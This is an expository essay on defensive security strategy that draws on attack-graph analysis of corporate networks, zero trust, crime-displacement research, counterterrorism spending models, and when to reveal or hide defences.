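| 5 | Help-desk computer | Technician's account | the technician logs on there |
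| 6 | Print server | Technician's account | the technician logs on there |
| 7 | Technician's account | Backup account | the technician can reset its password |
| 8 | Technician's account | Manager's account | the technician can reset its password |
| 9 | Backup account | Payroll database | the account copies the database every night |
| 10 | Manager's account | Payroll database | the manager approves the payroll |

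Counting steps outwards from the clerk gives the shortest route to the database. The shared server, the help-desk computer and the print server are one step away. The backup account and the technician's account are two steps away, and the database is three steps, along edges 1, 4 and 9.

Now the company blocks edge 1 by removing the clerk's rights on the shared server. The technician's account is still two steps away, but the backup account is now three steps away and the database is four. The intruder has four routes of that length to the database, because he can go through either of the two remaining machines and then through either the backup account or the manager's. Like the steel door on the warehouse, the block makes his task only slightly harder.

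If the company keeps blocking edges next to the clerk, it must also block 2 and 3, which makes three in all. Two blocks would be enough, either 9 and 10 or 9 and 8. One is not enough, because the routes 1–4–9 and 2–5–8–10 have no edge in common. In any graph of this kind, the smallest number of edges that cuts every route equals the largest number of routes that share no edge. A computer can find this *minimum cut* quickly, even in a big network.

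The company cannot block edge 9, because the backup account has to copy the database. The smallest cut left has three edges, such as 4, 7 and 8. A single rule forbidding powerful accounts to log on to ordinary machines would work better, because it removes edges 4, 5 and 6 and so closes every route. This is the tiering that Capita lacked. It gives the company a choke point, although no single edge it can block is one.

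### From whiteboards to BloodHound

Security teams once drew attack graphs by hand, sometimes on floor-to-ceiling whiteboards, which was impractical for graphs of more than about a hundred nodes. In 2002 Sheyner, Jha, Wing and colleagues automated the work in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*. They used a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can reach a forbidden state. An ordinary model checker gives one example of how the system could reach that state, but they modified theirs to find every way. In one of their examples, the network had two target computers behind a firewall, and the intruder could use four kinds of attack.

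Jha and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of security measures that would make a network safe. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is always quick on large networks. It is harder than finding a minimum cut because one measure can remove several edges, as the logon rule did. For each route, the defender would have to list the measures that would break it, then choose the fewest measures that include at least one from every list. With 40 possible measures, there are about a trillion combinations. They therefore offer a faster method that may recommend more measures than necessary, and they prove a limit on how many more.

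The graphs also grew too fast, which is the problem *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002) starts from. If 30 facts about a network can each be true or false, it has more than a billion possible states. MulVAL, a program first described in 2005, avoids this by making a node for each fact instead of each combination of facts. It takes a scanner's report of known flaws and the firewall's settings, then applies rules such as "an intruder who can connect to a server with this flaw can control it" until they yield no new facts. This works if the intruder never has to give up one advantage to gain another, which is usually a reasonable assumption about a network.

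BloodHound, released in 2016, made this kind of analysis routine for Windows accounts. It collects data from Active Directory, the Microsoft system that most large companies use to manage accounts and permissions, and shows the paths to the most powerful accounts. *State of Attack Path Management* (2025), published by BloodHound's maker SpecterOps, reports that the tool reveals permissions nobody uses, and that in some networks every employee had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years, without anyone noticing.

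Intruders use BloodHound too, as those at Capita did. Lambert thought defenders could have the advantage because they can see their whole network, while an intruder has to explore it piece by piece. BloodHound reduces that advantage by doing much of the exploring for the intruder. Many defenders have also not acted on what it shows. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) cites a 2025 report in which about 70 per cent of users in the surveyed networks had at least one path to the most critical accounts and systems.

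### Choosing what to block when the intruder re-plans

Recent research assumes that the intruder will see what the defender has blocked and look for another way. In *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025), the defender first blocks a limited number of edges in the attack graph, aiming to minimise the intruder's chance of success. The intruder knows which edges are blocked and plans his best attack accordingly. Each step may succeed, fail or give him away. If it fails, he can try another edge, but if the defender detects him, the attack is over.

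Forcing attackers onto a longer route therefore helps the defender even if that route stays open. If each step in the payroll example carries a 10 per cent risk of detection and never fails otherwise, a three-step attack succeeds 73 per cent of the time (0.9³) and a four-step attack 66 per cent (0.9⁴). Blocking edge 1 thus lowers the attacker's chance of success by only about 7 percentage points. The defender would probably gain more by improving detection, since a 30 per cent risk at each step would cut a three-step attack's chance of success to 34 per cent (0.7³).

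*Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) also assigns probabilities to connections. It multiplies them along each route and combines the results, so a defender can see which connection's removal would most reduce the intruder's chances.

Ngo's thesis deals with the connections that a company cannot remove. Earlier methods often assumed that the defender already knew which these were, but checking every connection takes an administrator a lot of time. Ngo's program shows the administrator one route at a time, and the administrator says which connection on it can be removed. This repeats until no route is left or the administrator has reviewed a set number of routes. The program chooses routes to keep the number of reviews as low as possible. The thesis also covers where to place decoys on routes that must stay open.

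These methods are better than just blocking the shortest route. However, the intruder in them re-plans only on the defender's map. He knows exactly what the defender has blocked, which most real intruders do not, but he can never use an edge that is missing from the map.

### What the map leaves out

Some edges are missing because nobody knows about the flaw that creates them. In July 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a widely used VMware product gave full control to any group of accounts with a particular name, no matter who had created it. SpecterOps found several real networks in which almost any user could have got into such a group. Until someone discovered the flaw, a map would have made those networks look safer than they were.

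Other edges depend on habits that no directory records. If an employee uses the same password on two separate networks, an intruder who steals it from one can enter the other.

The map also changes constantly. An administrator who logs on to an ordinary machine creates a new edge, which may disappear when she logs off. An intruder can wait on that machine until she logs on again. One of Ngo's models therefore records when each edge exists, whereas most earlier work used a single snapshot.

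Large companies also have far more routes than anyone can examine. Ngo writes that their graphs commonly contain hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of edges, and that a scan usually finds thousands of weaknesses. An algorithm can shorten the list, but someone still has to check that removing a permission will not stop a colleague from working.

These gaps are especially dangerous for a defender who relies on a minimum cut, which blocks only enough edges to close the routes on the map. Suppose the payroll company blocks edges 4, 7 and 8, but the technician also has a forgotten login to the database. The intruder can still reach the database in three steps. A rule that keeps powerful accounts off ordinary machines would have stopped him, even though the company didn't know about the login. Broad rules like this are safer than a minimum cut when the map is poor.

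### Zero trust and segmentation

*Zero trust* applies such rules to the whole network. A user gets no special trust for being inside it, and the system checks each request for access. In the standards institute NIST's version, a policy engine decides whether to allow a request, a policy administrator passes on the decision, and an enforcement point opens or refuses the connection. *Segmentation* divides the network into zones and restricts traffic between them. *Micro-segmentation* makes the zones much smaller, often one for each application.

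Segmentation removes many edges from an attack graph at once, and it also blocks some routes that nobody had mapped. Zero trust adds preconditions to the remaining edges, so a stolen password may no longer be enough without, for example, an approved device.

*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a university and a care organisation to compare a micro-segmented network with one that had no internal restrictions. With micro-segmentation, measures of exposure and resistance to attack improved by 60 to 90 per cent, and an intruder had to take twice as many steps from machine to machine. But in the unrestricted network every machine could connect directly to every other, so the doubling presumably means two steps instead of one. One of the four researchers also worked for a company that sells micro-segmentation.

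*Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) reports actual attacks, although on a very small network. An ordinary firewall allowed one user, Alice, to reach a server and blocked another, Bob. The researchers, acting as Bob, tried to reach the server through Alice's machine. They then added a system called NetZone, which attaches each user's access limits to his traffic, and it stopped all seven attacks. This is good evidence that such limits can stop an intruder from reaching a server through another user's machine. It is weaker evidence that they can stop an intruder who steals Alice's own account, since the server is supposed to accept her.

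The evidence from large working networks is weaker. NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy engineering centre, reports that a Navy cloud system met all 91 of the Pentagon's target requirements for zero trust and 60 of the 61 advanced ones in a 2024 assessment. Some testers attacked the system, but the published score counts requirements met and does not show how far an intruder could get. Akamai's *Microsegmentation means faster incident response, lower insurance premiums for organizations* surveyed 1,200 security and technology leaders, who reported that micro-segmentation reduced the time needed to contain ransomware, but Akamai sells the technology.

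A lack of segmentation seems to help intruders. In 2023 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, broke into another federal agency as an exercise, and nobody noticed for five months. Poor segmentation was one of the weaknesses CISA found, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. The agency it broke into also did not properly analyse its security alerts every day, which better segmentation would not have fixed.

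Many organisations also struggle to put segmentation in place. *Why network segmentation projects fail* (Dube, 2026) surveyed 400 American practitioners about failed projects. They commonly said they did not know what was on their network or which connections people needed, so they could not tell what was safe to block. Of twelve reasons for failure, fear of outages scored highest, at 4.2 out of 5, but all scored at least 3.8, so the ranking means little. Organisations with this fear often limit segmentation to lower-risk systems, which may leave open the ones an intruder most wants to reach.

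## What is a defence worth if the attacker goes elsewhere?

If a company segments some of its systems and intruders attack the rest instead, the new defences are worth less than they seem, because some of the attacks they stopped have only moved. But criminologists have looked for this kind of displacement in hundreds of studies and found it less often than most people expect. The evidence on terrorist groups is more limited and more discouraging.

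### How an attack can move

*Defining Displacement*, part of a Center for Problem-Oriented Policing guide for American police, counts it as displacement when offenders change their target, place, time, method or type of crime. A burglar who cannot get through a warehouse's steel door might break into a house, rob a warehouse across town, come back during opening hours, cut through the roof, or take up card fraud.

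The opposite effect, *diffusion of benefits*, happens when a defence also reduces crime it does not directly cover. If burglars know that a street has new cameras but not where the cameras stop, they may avoid the next street too.

A defence can be worthwhile even if some crime moves. If it prevents 100 burglaries on one estate and causes 50 more on the next, the town still has 50 fewer. But if the 50 displaced crimes each do twice as much harm as a burglary, the gain disappears. The guide calls displacement "benign" when it leaves less harm than before and "malign" when it leaves more.

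Displacement differs from channelling in what the defender intended. Suppose police drive a drug market out of a residential street and it reappears on an industrial estate. If they wanted it to move there, they have channelled it and can have officers waiting. Defenders can easily claim this intention afterwards, so the best evidence is what they prepared beforehand. For instance, it is unclear whether France built its forts to send the Germans through Belgium, but it certainly planned to fight them there.

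### How often does crime move?

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of measures, such as locks and lighting, that make a crime harder or riskier to commit. Of these, 102 gave some information about displacement or diffusion of benefits. Many looked for several forms, so there were 574 observations in all. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the observations and diffusion in 27 per cent.

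The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of these observations:

| What might change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Place was the only row in which diffusion was more common than displacement. In the other four rows together, displacement appeared in 28 per cent of observations and diffusion in 17 per cent. A town that protects one street therefore has some reason to hope that the next street will benefit, but less reason to hope that thieves will keep to the same targets and methods.

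These percentages show how often researchers saw signs of movement, not how much crime moved. Guerette and Bowers could compare the amounts in thirteen of the studies. When crime moved to another place, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction at the protected place.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the evaluations had weak designs, and that a few gave no data to support their findings. Some displacement may also go unrecorded, because a shoplifter who takes up internet fraud or a thief who starts stealing in another county may no longer appear in the local police figures. The true rate of displacement could therefore be well above 26 per cent.

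Researchers have tested police patrols more rigorously. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of extra policing at *hot spots*, the street corners and blocks where crime concentrates. In 27 of them, researchers chose at random which places got the extra police. Across all 65 studies, 62 of 78 tests found a noteworthy fall in crime or disorder. Forty tests also measured the effect on nearby areas, and on average they found a small benefit there too.

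The 40 results varied widely around that average. *Hot spots policing and crime reduction*, the journal version of the review, reports that 99.8 per cent of the variation was beyond what chance would explain. A police chief can't infer much from the average about what will happen in his own city.

### Bogotá

In 2016 the city of Bogotá ran a much larger experiment, which Blattman, Green and colleagues helped to design and described in *Place-based interventions at scale* (2019). They suspected that earlier studies had missed some displacement, because the typical hot-spot study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group and some looked for displacement only one or two blocks away.

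The experiment covered 1,919 streets, each running from one junction to the next. For eight months, 756 of them received 77 minutes of police patrols a day on top of the usual 92. The city also improved lighting and cleaning on 201 streets, some of which got the extra patrols too. Both treatments were assigned at random. The researchers then compared crime on the treated streets, the untreated streets in the experiment, and nearly 78,000 other streets within 250 metres.

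The measures prevented an estimated 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, while crime across the city rose by an estimated 800, or 2 per cent. Neither figure is statistically significant, so the patrols may not have increased crime. But the results appear to rule out a citywide fall of more than 2 or 3 per cent.

The total combines an estimated rise of 990 property crimes with a fall of 177 violent ones. Neither change is significant by itself, but the difference between them is. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who sees a policeman goes round the corner, whereas a man about to start a fight may calm down and not fight at all. They also cite a study from Mexico in which drug traffickers moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and an experiment in India in which drunk drivers took other roads to avoid police checkpoints.

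It is reasonable to believe both the Bogotá results and the earlier reviews. Most of the hot-spot studies came from American cities, where many criminals may have had nowhere convenient to go. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of areas larger than hot spots and still found that displacement was uncommon. Studies of larger areas should detect more of the offenders who move only a few streets away. But thieves who plan their crimes probably move more often than the average offender.

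### A defence that thieves cannot see

Diffusion can be very large when criminals cannot tell who has protection. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car that police can track after a theft. Thieves cannot see which cars have one, so it does not stop them from choosing a protected car. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) examines whether Lojack's spread through American cities made thieves more cautious in general.

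*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the NBER, an American economic research organisation, reports that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, while other crime barely changed. It puts the fall in car theft at 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles, though some of this may have had other causes.

Ayres and Levitt calculate that in high-crime areas one more Lojack brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost, but that the car's owner received less than a tenth of them. Most went to neighbours who had paid nothing. A visible lock, by contrast, can give the owner the full benefit and no reason to care if the thief takes a neighbour's car instead.

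### Metal detectors and terrorism

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and William Landes (1978) found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked whether terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack.

They counted international terrorist attacks of each type in every quarter from 1968 to 1988. Their model predicted the number of attacks of one type from the earlier numbers of all types, so it could show whether, for example, kidnappings tended to rise when hijackings fell. They then tested whether the numbers changed when governments introduced each of six policies. After the metal detectors arrived, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and attacks in which terrorists seized a building and held hostages increased.

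The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* reports that Enders found a one-for-one shift from hijackings to other types of attack. The same number of attacks can do more or less harm, though. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but the human toll was greater, which would be malign displacement. But Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack rose and fell together, so preventing one may sometimes reduce another.

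Later studies give stronger evidence that hijackings fell than that other attacks rose. *Testing a rational choice model* found fewer new hijacking attempts once airports had metal detectors and police at checkpoints. *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks*, from the START research centre at the University of Maryland, reports that the detectors reduced hijackings but not other types of attack. This is evidence against any diffusion of benefits, but it does not confirm that terrorists replaced every hijacking. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism.

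Enders and Sandler also had no comparable group of terrorists unaffected by the detectors, so they could not rule out that kidnappings and assassinations would have increased in the 1970s anyway. Still, substitution is a plausible explanation, because a group that wants hostages can take them in more than one way.

### What the defender keeps

Even if every attacker goes elsewhere, the defence may have some residual value. It can take several forms, and a defender should measure each separately:

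| Residual value | One way to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cost | extra resources the attacker needs | an enemy must spend many warheads to destroy silos |
| Delay | extra time before he reaches his objective | the siege of Lille used up the rest of the 1708 campaign |
| Warning | time between the alarm and serious damage | Capita had over three hours, but did not use them |
| Forces freed | troops or staff available elsewhere | France freed too few from the Maginot Line |
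| Weaker attackers screened out | share of would-be attackers who give up | many women left prostitution after a police campaign in London |

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes the London case. After police closed streets and intensively patrolled a prostitution market, researchers found little sign that the women who worked there had moved to other areas. Many had been in the trade only because it was an easy way to make money.

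When a defence deters the weaker attackers, those who remain are more dangerous on average. If 70 out of 100 would-be burglars give up, the 30 who continue are probably the best equipped. The owner is still better off but should expect a larger share of the remaining attempts to succeed.

### When the value is zero or negative

A defence does not make an attack any harder if the attacker has an equally good, unprotected alternative, such as a skylight that is as easy to get through as the door was before it was reinforced.

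A defence can leave its owner less safe if it gives him false confidence. An owner who buys a steel door and then dismisses his night watchman may be easier to rob than before, because the watchman also guarded the skylight. A displaced attack may also do more harm than the original would have, as Sandler feared.

A defender can also lose by strengthening one place with money that a weaker place needed.

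### Where to spend the next pound

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, models a government that must divide its money among possible targets when the attacker will choose which to strike. In the simplest version, money spent on one target has no effect on the others. The government should spend on the target most attractive to the attacker until it is no more attractive than the next, then on both together, and so on until the money runs out.

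Suppose a city has £2 million to protect a station, a stadium and a town hall. A successful attack would do 100 units of harm at the station, 60 at the stadium and 30 at the town hall. Attacks on an unprotected site always succeed, and spending £*x* million on a site cuts the chance of success to 1/(1 + *x*). The expected harm from an attack on site *i* is therefore

*vᵢ* / (1 + *xᵢ*),

where *vᵢ* is the harm a successful attack would do there. The attackers can see what the city has spent, and they choose the site where they expect to do the most harm.

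| How the city spends £2 million | Station | Stadium | Town hall | Harm at the attackers' best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| All on the station | 33 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Equally on all three | 60 | 36 | 18 | 60 |
| £1.5 million on the station, £0.5 million on the stadium | 40 | 40 | 30 | 40 |

The city needs £0.67 million to bring the expected harm from an attack on the station down to 60, level with the stadium. It then divides the rest so that both fall together to 40. The town hall gets nothing, because even without protection it is less attractive to the attacker than the other two. Moving the stadium's £0.5 million to the station would raise the expected harm from 40 to 60, because the attacker would choose the stadium.

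This division also protects the city if it has misjudged what the attackers want, because the expected harm is at most 40 whichever site they choose. If the city knew that they would attack only the station, it could spend everything there and reduce the harm to 33, so in this example good intelligence about their aims would reduce the harm by about 7 units.

Powell also considers measures that protect every site, such as border defence and intelligence. Suppose £0.5 million of police work would stop a quarter of all plots, whatever their target. If the city split the remaining £1.5 million between the station and the stadium, expected harm would fall to about 34. Governments can also try to capture or kill the attackers, which *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) classes as a proactive measure. Terrorists in prison cannot switch to another target. Some spending is useful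 even if no attack comes. For example, preparations for a biological attack may also help in a natural epidemic.

The rule becomes expensive to follow when there are many similar targets. If the city also has fifty shopping centres, each as attractive to the attacker as the stadium, its £2 million will reduce the expected harm only to about 59. Getting it down to 40 would cost £27 million. This supports an argument that the political scientist John Mueller makes in a paper recommended by Schneier (2008). Mueller argues that protection makes sense only when a defender can cover a whole class of targets and a successful attack would have very serious consequences.

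### Would a more capable planner move more often?

Much of the good news about displacement depends on the limits of ordinary criminals. They tend to stay near places they know and stick to familiar methods. Some have little time, and others are kept out of the next street by rival criminals who already control it. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, even highly motivated offenders need time to scout new areas or learn new methods.

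A planner with a lasting goal, wide knowledge and plenty of time would have few of these limits. Bogotá's thieves and Mexico's drug traffickers already seem to move more than the average offender. A defender should expect such a planner to move whenever he would gain more than he lost by moving, rather than in only 26 per cent of cases.

The terrorism findings are a closer match, because terrorist groups plan and can wait. But these groups are small, and their members may know how to carry out only certain kinds of attack. A more capable attacker could probably switch faster and among more methods.

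Such an attacker would also reduce some of the value a defence keeps after it is bypassed. Screening out amateurs doesn't stop him, though it may still be worthwhile if amateurs are also a threat. He can allow for a delay by starting earlier, unless the delay gives the defender time to discover him or build something better. The extra effort and expense of another route are harder to avoid, but skill narrows the differences between routes, so a burglar who climbs as easily as he walks can use the skylight as easily as the door.

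Diffusion of benefits is also less certain. Car thieves became cautious because they couldn't tell which cars had Lojack. A patient planner might learn which targets are protected by testing them, although each attempt would use up some of his resources and might give him away.

Crime studies also measure averages over many offences, and a town that prevents a quarter of its burglaries has done well even if the rest continue. But when a single successful attack would be ruinous, the defender needs to know whether any route within the attacker's means is still open, which an average doesn't show.

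Powell's rule carries over better because it assumes an attacker who studies every target and picks the best. But it doesn't help with a target the defender has overlooked, just as the steel door didn't help against a tunnel the warehouse owner had never heard of.

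## Should a defender reveal its defences or hide them?

Lojack seems to have worked so well because thieves knew that the transmitters existed but couldn't tell which cars had one. Most defenders find it harder to deter attackers without helping them adapt. A defence must be known to deter anyone, but attackers can study what they know about. A guard dog won't deter a burglar who doesn't know about it, but a burglar who has watched the dog for a week may bring food to distract it. It is often best to publish part of a defence and hide the rest.

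### Why a cipher can be public and a minefield can't

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, as *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* translates it, is that the system should "not demand secrecy" and be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. The third is that its users can change the key whenever they like. These two requirements are the source of *Kerckhoffs's principle*, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

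An army that uses one cipher at hundreds of telegraph stations will eventually lose a manual or a clerk to the enemy. Replacing the cipher means retraining every operator, but changing the key takes a moment. If the key has 20 digits, an enemy who has the manual and tries a billion keys a second needs about 3,000 years to try them all. With a good cipher, he learns nothing from a key that is nearly right. So the army loses little by letting outsiders see the design, and they may find a flaw in it before the enemy does.

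The secret in a minefield is where the mines are. If the defender publishes their locations, the enemy can walk around them. Even if he keeps them secret, the enemy can discover the mines one at a time, and the defender can move them only by sending engineers out to dig.

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, tried to explain when each approach is right in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). He imagines a householder who digs a pit in a path and covers it with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser. But a trespasser who jumps clear will avoid it the next night, and one who falls in may have friends who hear the crash. Secrecy therefore helps most when attacks are few, attackers learn little from each one, and they can't share what they learn.

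Suppose three paths lead to the house and only one has a pit. The first trespasser has one chance in three of falling in. Either way, his friends then know a safe path and face no risk. If the householder fills in the pit each day and digs another on a randomly chosen path, every trespasser faces the same one chance in three.

Swire makes an exception for surveillance. Filming people does not reveal a hidden camera to them, so it can stay secret through many attacks, at least until someone publishes the pictures. He also points out that some defences gain almost nothing from secrecy, because attackers can see a high wall or a mass of tanks on an open plain and judge whether they are strong enough to attack it.

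Software is at the other extreme. In *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) disputed one of Swire's examples, arguing that an attacker can run a program on his own computer and attack it as often as he likes. Swire replied that the attacker can't do this when the program runs only on somebody else's machine. The reply is fair but limited, because most companies run software that anyone can buy. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* summarises Swire as saying that secrecy makes more sense where probing a system is impossible, expensive or pointless.

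### One guard and two storerooms

A *security game* is a mathematical model in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. Suppose one guard protects two storerooms, with goods worth 4 in the first and 2 in the second. A thief raids one storeroom and gets its goods unless the guard is there.

A guard who always stands at the first storeroom leaves the thief the 2 in the second. If the guard is instead at the first on a share *p* of nights, chosen at random, the thief can expect

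4(1 − *p*) from the first storeroom and 2*p* from the second.

As *p* rises, the first storeroom becomes less attractive and the second more so. The owner does best when the two are equally attractive, which happens when 4 − 4*p* = 2*p*, or *p* = 2/3.

| Nights the guard spends at the first storeroom | Thief expects from the first | From the second | Thief's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0 | 4 |
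| half | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| two thirds | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| all | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Choosing the guard's storeroom by a fair coin toss is no better than leaving him where he was, so the odds of guarding each storeroom have to reflect what it is worth.

The owner can publish these odds, since hiding them would gain him nothing against a clever thief. Without knowing anything about the guard, the thief can expect 4/3 by choosing at random, raiding the first storeroom a third of the time and the second otherwise. His expected take is the same wherever the guard is, because he has a two-thirds chance of getting 2 if the guard is at the first storeroom and a one-third chance of getting 4 if the guard is at the second.

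But the owner has to hide where the guard is each night. A thief who can look through the window will take 2 on two thirds of nights and 4 on the others, an average of 8/3. That is twice as much as before, and more than he would get if the guard never moved. The published odds are like Kerckhoffs's cipher, and each night's draw is like the key.

In some games the defender gains by announcing his policy. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, gives an example in which the two sides' interests are not completely opposed. Each cell shows the defender's score first and the other side's second.

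| | Other side plays C | Other side plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

A earns the defender 1 more than B whatever the other side plays, so the other side expects A and plays C, and the defender gets 2. If he publicly commits to tossing a coin between A and B, the other side expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so it plays D and the defender averages 3.5. This only works if the other side believes him, because once it has settled on D, he would earn more by playing A every time.

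### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport used to set up one vehicle checkpoint a day, rotating through the roads in a fixed order. Anyone who recorded the locations could have predicted the next one. In August 2007 the police began scheduling the checkpoints with ARMOR, a program based on a security game, and that November they began using it for dog patrols in the terminals.

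The police tell ARMOR how much damage an attacker using each road could do and how likely a checkpoint there is to catch the attacker. They also describe several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-financed groups. The program calculates the best probability for each combination of checkpoints, then draws one combination at random. Pita and colleagues give the example of two checkpoints for three roads, one of which matters much less than the others. The program might cover the two important roads 70 per cent of the time and each of the other pairs 15 per cent of the time. Each important road would then have a checkpoint 85 per cent of the time, and the third road 30 per cent.

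In the model, ARMOR's schedule does much better than one that gives every option the same odds. Three dog units on ARMOR's schedule scored higher than six assigned to terminals with equal probability. Adding a second checkpoint made one type of attacker give up. These results depend on attackers valuing the targets as the police think they do.

Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, looked for other evidence, though some of them had helped to build ARMOR. In laboratory games, volunteers earned money by stealing treasure from pirates whose guards followed various schedules. ARMOR's schedules did better than guarding every target with equal odds in every version of the game, even when players could not observe the guards. At the airport, seven stops in January 2009 turned up firearms, including 22 guns in one car.

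The laboratory games are better evidence than ARMOR's results in the field, although the volunteers were not terrorists. Nobody can count the attacks that ARMOR deterred, and the police had also begun to run several checkpoints at once, which would have produced more finds under any schedule. Pita and colleagues say that earlier arrests did not come from a controlled experiment.

Television and newspapers covered ARMOR widely. Taylor and colleagues think the publicity did no harm, because ARMOR is already designed for attackers who know the policy, and that it may deter some of them. The storeroom example supports this view as long as the day's draw stays secret. But a lookout who drives round the airport can phone an accomplice to say which roads are clear, like the thief at the window. The police now move checkpoints during the day, so his report soon goes out of date.

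### When it pays to hide or lie

Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier (2011) study the choice more generally in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*. They ask whether a defender who moves first should publish the truth about its defences, publish something false or say nothing.

The answer depends mainly on what the attacker already knows. According to Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), when both sides know everything about each other except the defences and play only once, telling the truth is always at least as good for the defender as secrecy, because the attacker could have worked out the best defence anyway. Disclosure also tends to be better when only the defender lacks information. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender who doesn't know which targets the attacker prefers and an attacker who can see what is protected. By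 making a defence visible, the defender can steer the attacker towards a place where an attack would do less harm.

Secrecy or deception can be better than disclosure when the defender knows something the attacker does not. Suppose a museum discovers that the lock on one gallery is faulty and cannot replace it for a month. Announcing extra guards for that gallery would tell thieves where to look, so the museum does better to post them quietly.

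Dummy cameras show how far a bluff can go. Suppose a burglar gains 10 from robbing a shop if no camera films him and loses 20 if one does. If the box above the door contains a real camera with probability *q*, he can expect

10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*,

which is negative once *q* is more than a third. A chain with 300 shops can therefore protect all of them with 300 identical boxes and 101 real cameras, and can even announce the number. If it buys only 50 and burglars find out, they will ignore the boxes. Carter's plan to hide MX missiles among empty shelters relied on similar arithmetic.

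### When governments show secret weapons

Some military capabilities stop working once the enemy understands them. Green and Long (2017) call these "clandestine capabilities" in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. They suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal one should consider how hard it would be to replace and how easily the enemy could counter it. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, they find that states in peacetime rivalries are more willing to signal a capability that they might be able to duplicate and that the enemy may struggle to counter.

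In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet government lied about how it had happened. The United States exposed the lie by releasing recordings of Soviet air-defence radio traffic, which also revealed that it had been listening. The intercepts were useful to American intelligence, but it had other sources. To stop the interception, the Soviets would have had to make expensive changes to their radio procedures and encryption, and their air-defence command was powerful and slow to reform. East German intelligence sources claimed that the Americans also had a way, codenamed CANOPY WING, to disrupt Soviet military command systems. Green and Long think the Americans kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily.

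They also describe a third course, in which a government shows that a weapon works but misleads the enemy about how. The United States seems to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s by feeding false technical information to Soviet spies. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting stealth aircraft. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* adds that revealing part of a capability may lead rivals to waste money on countermeasures to something they only half understand.

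The pattern is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from unconfirmed intelligence claims, and Green and Long often have to infer why officials made their choices. Their two questions also leave out the danger that an adversary might copy a revealed capability, which was the main reason the British held Window back.

### Decoys in a computer network

The best experimental evidence on hiding and revealing comes from computer networks. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed an experiment in which professional security testers spent a day attacking a simulated company network of 50 real machines. For about half of the testers, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines would but could not be broken into. The researchers told some of the testers with decoys, and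 some of those without, that there might be deception on the network. This produced four groups of 28 to 35 people, 123 in all.

The table gives the average number of alerts per person from EternalBlue attacks on real machines. EternalBlue is a well-known method of breaking into Windows computers.

| | Not told of deception | Told there might be deception |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 3.87 | 3.82 |
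| 50 decoys | 2.90 | 0.87 |

The decoys wasted the testers' time. On the network with decoys, 52 per cent of the commands that named a particular machine included a decoy's address. Half the machines were decoys, so the testers did about as well as if they had picked targets at random. Every one of these testers also set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine, so a defender watching the alarms would have had warning. Thirteen people stole valuable files from the network without decoys and six from the network with them, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

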